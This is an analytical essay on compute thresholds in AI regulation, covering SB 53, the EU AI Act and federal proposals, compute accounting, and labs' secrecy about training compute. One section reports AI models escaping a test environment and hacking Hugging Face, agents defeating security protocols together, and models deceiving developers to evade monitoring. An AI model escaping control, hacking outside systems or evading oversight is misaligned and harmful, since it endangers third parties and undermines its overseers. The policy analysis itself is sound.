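SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model they release. Other frontier developers need to publish only a high-level report. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but revenue below the threshold would therefore have the lighter duties, however large its models.

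New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on spending more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of the three state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. New York's legislature passed its bill before California's passed SB 53, so any influence on New York's law came mostly through the amendments.

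SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill, covered a model only if it passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. According to a California State Assembly analysis, only a new law could change the dollar figure. At the prices Jack Clark assumed in 2023, the two thresholds nearly matched, since 10^26 operations cost about $104 million. If the price of computing then halved, a model would have needed about 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The cost test would have kept raising the effective compute threshold as prices fell, without anyone deciding to raise it. SB 53's compute threshold changes only if the legislature changes it.

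Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

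In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that the model has no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The exact number therefore matters less than in California, where a model at 9 × 10^25 is outside the law and officials have no power to include it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power late in the bill's passage.

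The rescinded American rule required licences to export the weights of closed models, the trained parameters that a company keeps to itself. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights, so the threshold for needing a licence would have risen as open models improved. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

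The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 training operations, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission introduced it as a guide in its July 2025 guidelines and allowed exceptions, such as a large model that only transcribes speech. On this test, GPT-3 and Google's Meena would count as general-purpose, but Turing-NLG would not, because it took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations to train.

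### What belongs in the total?

GPT-3's compute total covered a single training run on human-written text. Developers now train models in several stages, often on text generated by other models, and each stage raises a question about what to count.

Reinforcement learning is one such stage. The model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6. Suppose the developer generates four attempts and trains on only one of them, with all four the same length. The cost per parameter, for each token used in learning, is then:

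(4 × 2) + 6 = 14 operations

A developer that counted only the learning step would report 43% of the total. According to the California Department of Technology, SB 53's definition of a frontier model expressly includes reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that all 14 operations count, because the attempts are part of reinforcement learning, but this is not explicit in the definition.

Synthetic data, meaning text a model writes for use in training, can make a larger difference. The AI Act's recitals include generating it in cumulative training compute. SB 53's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generating synthetic data.

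In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters could learn from 10 trillion tokens written by a model with 500 billion active parameters.

Training the small model: 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing the text: 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1 × 10^25 FLOP

The small model's total is 1.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just above the European threshold, if it includes the compute the larger model used to write the training data. Without that compute, the small model is far below every threshold for frontier models. Neither total includes the compute used to train the larger model, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

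Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text is also difficult in practice. If a developer trains five models on the same text, it could count all of that compute toward each model or a fifth of it toward each. If it bought the text or found it online, it may not know which model generated it. New York's 2025 bill avoided much of this calculation by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A regulator would still have to establish that the model was distilled, and developers don't always say how they obtained their data.

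### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Many companies build on a model that someone else has trained and published. California's SB 53 counts the original training compute toward a modified model's total, so even light fine-tuning of a model above 10^26 operations produces another frontier model. However, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed that threshold. The law therefore does not cover a start-up that only fine-tunes a very large open model. A bill that copied SB 53's definition of a model but not its definition of a developer would cover many small firms.

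The European guidelines address the same problem with a proportional threshold. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.3 × 10^25. That much compute would cost about $13 million at Clark's 2023 prices, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold.

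A company that cannot find out how much compute the original model took uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter of the limit for Llama. This fallback is always lower than a third of the original's actual compute, because a model presumed to have systemic risk has already passed 10^25. A company that builds on a model with a secret training total can therefore take on legal duties sooner than one that does the same amount of work on a model with a published total.

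A proportional rule can also miss successive changes. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's training compute, none reaches the one-third threshold, but the final model has had almost twice the compute of the original. I think this gap is minor for now, because few companies use close to 30% of a frontier model's training compute to modify it. That could change if developers of derived models start using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

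### Counting before the training is finished

Lawmakers want to know about a powerful model before its release, so a developer has to estimate its training compute in advance. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

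But plans can change during training. A developer might expect to use 8 × 10^24 operations, then add 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning because early results were good, taking the model past the European threshold of 10^25 months after the original estimate. An ordinary estimation error can also hide that a model is over the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and a true total 30% above 8 × 10^24 would be 1.04 × 10^25.

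California requires its Department of Technology to review SB 53's definitions and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider several of these problems, namely whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a narrow count, because a total that includes synthetic data and discarded attempts is harder to predict and much harder for outsiders to check, though it gives a fuller picture of what went into a model.

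### How many models will cross the lines?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, divided it among larger and smaller models in roughly the same proportions as in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. They gave ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true number, because both the growth in training compute and its division among models were uncertain.

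One forecast projects that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. It also projects that each year will add more models than the year before.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release. The forecast of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028 would require about 21 new models a year at the low end and 79 at the high end. The average until then had been around 13, so the low end requires only a moderate acceleration. In 2025, Epoch AI itself forecast about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts suggest that a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2023 will cover a large part of the industry's output within a few years.

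More models may not mean many more regulated companies, because one developer may release several large models a year. SB 53's revenue test also limits how many companies have the main duties, however many models are released. The EU has no such test, so growth in the number of models matters more there.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. On their median forecast, it would capture only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. If Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, is the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, between the European and Californian ones.

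A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it assumes that a model becomes less of a concern once larger ones exist. If a model is capable enough to help someone make a weapon, it is still dangerous after a larger one arrives. Companies would also need to know the size of a competitor's largest run to work out their own duties.

### Why did SB 53 miss the Hugging Face hack?

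In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California found that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). "Threshold" could mean an amount of compute or an amount of harm, and which one it means matters to anyone who wants to amend the law.

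Developers must report critical safety incidents that involve their frontier models, as the statute's text on Counsel Stack shows. An incident therefore has to pass the compute line and also fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
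- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An intrusion into a company's computers with no reported deaths or injuries doesn't fit the first three descriptions. The fourth is closer, since the models had escaped a controlled environment. But a model can escape without deceiving its developer, and the state would also have had to find a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

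The definition of harm is therefore enough to explain the exclusion. There is no good evidence that the compute threshold contributed, though it is unclear whether all the models involved exceeded 10^26 operations. If the definition was the obstacle, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference.

The state's proposed remedies fit this reading. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarised a report by state officials and outside experts. The summary gives no reason for the exclusion, but it calls for wider incident reporting and does not mention a lower compute threshold. It also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design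 its successors. Baseline standards for every company would make the compute threshold less important in California, although legislators might still use one to decide who needs the most expensive testing.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident was broader than the later bill's and included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack qualified.

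OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom issued an order in September that set up the expert review. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols, sometimes working together. The Department of Technology's separate review of the definitions had stopped taking public comments on 1 June, before OpenAI's request.

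Despite the gap in SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under other laws on 16 November, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). But a lawsuit comes after the damage, whereas a duty to report could warn officials about a pattern of smaller incidents. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators, starting in January, on the November recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

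### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that federal law cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected almost at once. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

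Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. He said rules meant for those models would reach less capable ones, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. The gap he described is plausible, though slightly high compared with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is 50 times the proposed threshold.

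Under the proposal's other condition, the rules would cover only large developers, so a small firm could pass 10^25 operations without taking on any duties. Sacks's objection would be strong against a compute threshold alone, since 10^25 operations cost only about $10 million at Clark's 2023 prices and computing has kept getting cheaper. If the threshold is combined with a size test, the objection depends on how that test changes over time. A fixed revenue limit would reach more firms as the industry grew, but Congress could index or raise it. The treatment of modified models also matters, because a start-up that builds on an open model can inherit more than 10^25 operations without paying for them.

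A law that exempts small firms would impose no duties on a small company with a dangerous model. Newsom saw a similar weakness in SB 1047.

A low threshold is also weak evidence that a law is strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised Anthropic's draft from the opposite direction to Sacks. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a bill can cover many models and require little of their developers.

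Congress has three more demanding proposals before it, none of them law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
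- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The definition of an advanced model would be especially important in the MONITOR Act. SB 53 requires a developer just above the threshold to publish documents, whereas a licensing law would bar it from releasing its model until the regulator agreed. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to keep its count low or to dispute what belongs in it.

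None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to calculate one total under federal law and another under California law. SB 53 could bring the two together, because it requires the Department of Technology, when reviewing California's definitions, to align them with any federal definition if doing so is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have strong grounds to recommend the same threshold, but California's legislature would still have to vote for it.

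## Why did laboratories stop publishing training compute?

Every law with a compute threshold depends on a training compute figure that the leading developers no longer publish. OpenAI gave GPT-3's to three significant figures in 2020, but it gave none for GPT-4 in March 2023, and its main competitors now mostly keep theirs secret too. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Competition explains most of the secrecy since then, although some companies have released a figure when it suited them.

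### What did companies gain from openness in 2020?

Some of the companies' motives for publishing are clear from what they wrote. Microsoft was promoting its software and cloud service, and Google's researchers were demonstrating GShard. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI were arguing that language models improve steadily as training compute grows, and they needed compute figures to plot that curve. NeurIPS, the AI conference where they presented the paper, also asked authors to describe the computers they had used. OpenAI had little to lose by publishing, since it had not yet begun selling access to GPT-3.

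Observers have only guessed at other motives. Publishing big numbers may have helped laboratories recruit engineers who wanted to work on the largest models, or persuade investors that the next model would need far more money. None of the companies gave either as a reason. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so GPT-3's figures cannot have prompted that deal, though they may have helped with later ones.

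### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omission to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

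OpenAI still used compute to show how well it understood its own training. It had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But the charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the scaling law had held over a wide range without learning how many operations any of the models had taken. Ratios also let a company advertise scale without disclosing the total, as xAI did in February 2025 when it said Grok 3 had ten times the compute of earlier leading models.

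Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important of the company's two reasons at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. The safety argument is stronger for training methods than for compute totals. A description of the method might help someone build a dangerous model, whereas a compute total would mainly help them estimate the budget they needed.

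A model's total training compute reveals little about how the model works, but rivals can combine it with the model's test scores to work out how much capability the developer got from each operation. A rival that needed twice the compute to reach the same scores would learn that it was missing improvements that could roughly halve its compute.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies should publish training compute so that outsiders can tell whether progress comes from more computing or from better methods. Growth in computing depends on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Better methods face fewer physical limits, so progress that relies on them could be much faster. But competitors would learn just as much from the published figure.

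Secrecy about compute may also help to hide the amount of training data. Anyone who knows a dense model's compute and parameter count can turn the rule of six around to find the number of tokens. For GPT-3:

(3.14 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 175 × 10^9) ≈ 299 billion tokens

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and mentions a case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. But a token count does not identify any book or website, so fear of lawsuits is probably a minor reason for withholding compute.

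### Who still publishes?

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their most important models. Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the operations in the final training run, the total including experiments, the training time, the hardware, who provided it, how the company divided its computing among teams, and the energy, water and carbon emissions involved. The average score for compute was 26%:

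| Compute score | Companies | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer | All nine items |
| 44% | DeepSeek | Training time, hardware, provider, division among teams |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta | Provider and one other item |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | Provider only |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | None |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training runs. By these standards, the GPT-3 paper would have earned perhaps two points out of nine, for reporting its total training compute and for naming Microsoft as the provider. OpenAI earned none for o3, the model that Wan and colleagues assessed.

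The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions, made others stricter, and assessed several companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Meta gave a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B less than a year before it released Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes how Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and how Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

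Wan and colleagues think companies may now see their computing power as a central competitive advantage. They also note that the models believed to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers, which fits that explanation. But competition does not keep every company silent, since IBM answered every question about compute, while Midjourney answered none.

Differences in customers may partly explain why some companies disclose more than others. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford CRFM website, compares the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses with the other nine. The four earned about five times as many points on average for disclosing what went into their models, including data and compute. Business customers may demand this information before they buy. Yet Amazon, one of the four, disclosed only its compute provider.

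Whether a company publishes its models' weights also seems to affect how much it discloses about compute. The five companies with open models averaged 40% on compute, compared with 17% for the eight with closed models. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, so its developer has less to keep secret. With so few companies, though, IBM and Writer have a large effect on both averages.

Epoch AI's database covers many more models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) found that half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, because researchers could not make even a rough estimate. Most of the other figures are estimates, and developers supplied only a few. On Ritchie's timeline of leading models, none has a compute total from its developer, and almost none from the past year has an estimate.

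Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same database but treats the gaps as less serious. It considers the growth of training compute measurable because researchers can estimate the totals independently. That is reasonable for the long-term trend, but much less so for the newest models, which regulators most want to know about. Missing figures have already distorted the trend in parameter counts. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because the largest developers stopped reporting them.

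The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both scored zero on compute and now compete most directly, have called for more openness. Bachler quotes Sam Altman as saying in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted to "be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei as writing that month that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

### How do outsiders estimate a secret total?

Researchers can estimate training compute by counting operations or from the chips used and the training time. When they lack the figures for either method, they infer compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI sometimes also relies on leaks. It sorts its estimates into three groups, which it expects to be accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

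An error of that size can make an estimate useless for legal purposes. Suppose Epoch AI put a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and rated the estimate in its least certain group. The true figure could then be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^23, far below the European threshold, to 6 × 10^26, six times the Californian one.

The first attempts to estimate GPT-4 were even further apart. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of GPT-4's release, took OpenAI's chart of its loss and compared it with the 2020 scaling law. If GPT-4 was a dense model that followed that law, it would have had about 17 trillion parameters and needed 28 trillion training tokens. If it was a mixture of experts, about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens seemed more realistic. By the rule of six, these guesses imply:

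6 × (17 × 10^12) × (28 × 10^12) = 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP

6 × (1.1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first total is more than 200 times the second. The later outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 is close to the second total, but partly by luck. Only the active parameters in a mixture of experts count toward training compute, so the second guess should give a lower total than the one shown here.

Test scores are the weakest basis for an estimate. To find models that might have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for those that outscored models known to have used slightly less, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated their compute from their scores when it had no better evidence. This method works only if developers get similar performance from the same amount of compute. A developer with unusually good methods will seem to have used more compute than it did. Such estimates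 also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they assume that it does.

A company's total spending is also a poor guide to the compute used for a particular model. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. At the prices Jack Clark assumed in 2023, that would buy about 1.4 × 10^28 operations, nearly 30 times the estimate for training Grok 4. But the spending also covers experiments and answering customers' requests, and outsiders do not know how much went into any one training run.

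### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. According to its technical report, training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

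DeepSeek did not need to state the number of operations, because readers could calculate it:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the training compute by the GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak speed, so actual utilisation was below a third. The speed is realistic, and the published figures are consistent with one another.

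DeepSeek had written that the cost covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Commentators nevertheless often treated it as the cost of the whole programme and compared it with the far larger sums that American companies were spending on research, staff and data centres. The fairer comparison is with Li's $4.6 million for GPT-3, which is also a rental price for a single run. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fifth more and took more than ten times as much compute.

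Figures from IBM and Writer give a rough idea of what such a figure omits. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its small Granite models cost $10 million. Only $2 million of that went on the final pre-training run, $4 million went on processing data, and the rest went on searching for good training settings and on later stages of training. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, including $6 million for compute and around $1.5 million for research and development. If DeepSeek's final run accounted for between a fifth and four-fifths of the cost of its programme, the whole programme would have cost between $7 million and $28 million. Even the upper figure may be much too low, because a company trying to match the best models probably runs more experiments than IBM did for a small one.

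DeepSeek had good reason to publish V3's compute figures. It reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, and Meta had used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama. An outsider estimating V3's compute from its test scores would have guessed at least ten times too high. In 2020 companies had drawn attention to their models with high compute figures, but by late 2024 a low figure could impress people more because it was evidence of skill.

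### What Anthropic told Ethan Mollick

Anthropic's disclosure about Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much smaller and less formal. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, added a note to his article on the model after publishing it. The note said Anthropic had told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog).

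The two statements can be checked against each other. Suppose "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, and take Clark's assumptions for the H100. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations in a 16-bit format and twice as many in an 8-bit one:

$20 million, 16-bit: 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

$50 million, 8-bit: 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The whole range is below 10^26, as Anthropic said. It is also above the European threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic did not mention, but this is less certain because the cost may include failed runs. Clark's 50% allowance for such problems would lower the bottom of the range to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Anthropic also used chips from Google and Amazon, which may have had a different price per operation.

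Anthropic may simply have wanted to correct an impression that the model was larger than it was. By then 10^26 had become a familiar way to describe a model's size, probably because laws and proposals used it. Avoiding regulation is an unlikely motive, because President Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty at 10^26 in January 2025 and California did not pass SB 53 until September.

Anthropic privately gave one writer an upper limit and a vague price, but did not say whether they covered reinforcement learning or synthetic data. When Wan and colleagues assessed its next generation, Claude 4, they found no disclosures about compute.

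### Have legal thresholds encouraged secrecy?

Legal thresholds cannot be why laboratories first stopped publishing training compute, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figure a month before Matheny proposed a numerical threshold to Congress and seven months before Biden's order adopted one. The thresholds could still have given companies a further reason not to publish. A developer that publishes a total above 10^25 operations effectively admits that European law presumes its model to pose systemic risk, and one that publishes a total slightly below that invites questions about what it left out.

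Meta's behaviour in 2024 counts against this explanation. In July, after the European Union had adopted the AI Act, Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which was almost four times the Act's threshold. Several other companies disclosed their training compute for the first time in the transparency index of May 2024, after the American and European thresholds had become public.

Most of the companies that kept disclosing were below both thresholds. AI21 Labs' total was less than 10^24 operations. At Clark's prices, IBM's $2 million and Writer's $6 million would each have bought fewer than 10^25. Thresholds that discouraged disclosure would produce this pattern, but so would competition, since developers of smaller models have fewer secrets that the leading laboratories would want. The available evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations.

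A developer might also understate its total, for example by leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data or for discarded attempts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that contributed to the final system, which would close some of these gaps. It adds that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models. A company would then gain less by presenting closely related models as separate.

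If companies were keeping their compute totals low, an unusual number of models would fall just under a threshold. Economists detect tax avoidance the same way, by looking for incomes bunched just below the point where a higher rate begins. This method cannot work with public estimates of training compute, because even Epoch AI's most confident estimates may be wrong by a factor of three. The few known cases are not suspicious. Llama 3 70B fell slightly short of the 10^25 threshold, but Meta released a model far above it three months later. No public evidence shows that any company has understated a total to avoid a legal duty.

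### What can regulators demand in private?

The AI Act gives European officials access to figures that companies do not publish. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute and time used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies false information. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to keep these records unless their models pose systemic risk.

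The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, again with protection for trade secrets. The list would not reliably show which models exceeded the 10^25 threshold for training compute, because the Commission can include models below it and leave out models above it.

California's SB 53 requires less disclosure. Developers do not have to publish their total training compute, and they may remove trade secrets from the documents they do publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

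Confidential reporting answers the objection about competition, provided officials can keep the figures safe. It also weakens any claim that the calculation is too much trouble because, as Ritchie points out, companies already have to know their totals for regulators. But it leaves independent researchers with the same rough estimates as before. The Commission could help them without exposing individual models by publishing a combined annual total, as long as enough companies contributed that none could work out a rival's share.

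## Does training compute still indicate risk?

Using training compute as a proxy for risk assumes that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The first assumption holds on average but often fails for individual models, and better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Whether the second holds depends on what a model is good at, what safeguards it has and who can use it, and training compute measures none of these.

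### Is a rough filter good enough?

Lennart Heim argued for thresholds in April 2024 in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, a later version of which he wrote with Leonie Koessler. Developers can easily calculate training compute before they start, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. Cloud companies can check the total without learning how the model works. A high threshold also spares small developers. Heim thought such a rule would be hard to evade, since using less compute would usually make the model weaker and so less risky. A developer could more easily lower a model's score on a particular test without weakening the model.

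Heim did not claim that compute measures risk precisely. Passing the threshold would trigger testing and reporting, and officials would use the results to decide what else to require. Pistillo and colleagues take the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and add that a threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

Hooker (2024), who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She pointed out that neither the American order nor the European law justified its number. Researchers can predict a model's loss, but not which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can show that risk rises sharply at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but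 these problems also appear in models far below either threshold.

Pistillo and colleagues agree that abilities are hard to predict, but draw the opposite conclusion. If the largest models may have unseen abilities, governments have good reason to test those models first. Some researchers think that sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that such scoring is often appropriate. For example, people care how often a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding each crash.

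If a compute threshold catches harmless models, the only result is some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold are a much bigger problem, since nothing triggers a test. The usefulness of compute as a filter therefore depends mostly on how capable a model can be while staying under the threshold.

### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

Hooker's most direct evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 22 times as many parameters.

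These comparisons use parameters, though, and the gap in compute was smaller. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B still performed better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's argument, but a fivefold gap is much less striking than a 22-fold one.

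Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a method yields per unit of training compute. A widely cited estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, compares three estimates with halving times of about eight, six and seven and a half months. These agree less than they seem to, because the last comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which studied the price of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

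Newer models suggest faster gains. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how fast the compute needed to reach each level of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, Scher used only the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average that weighted the levels by Scher's judgement was 60-fold. These figures describe how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

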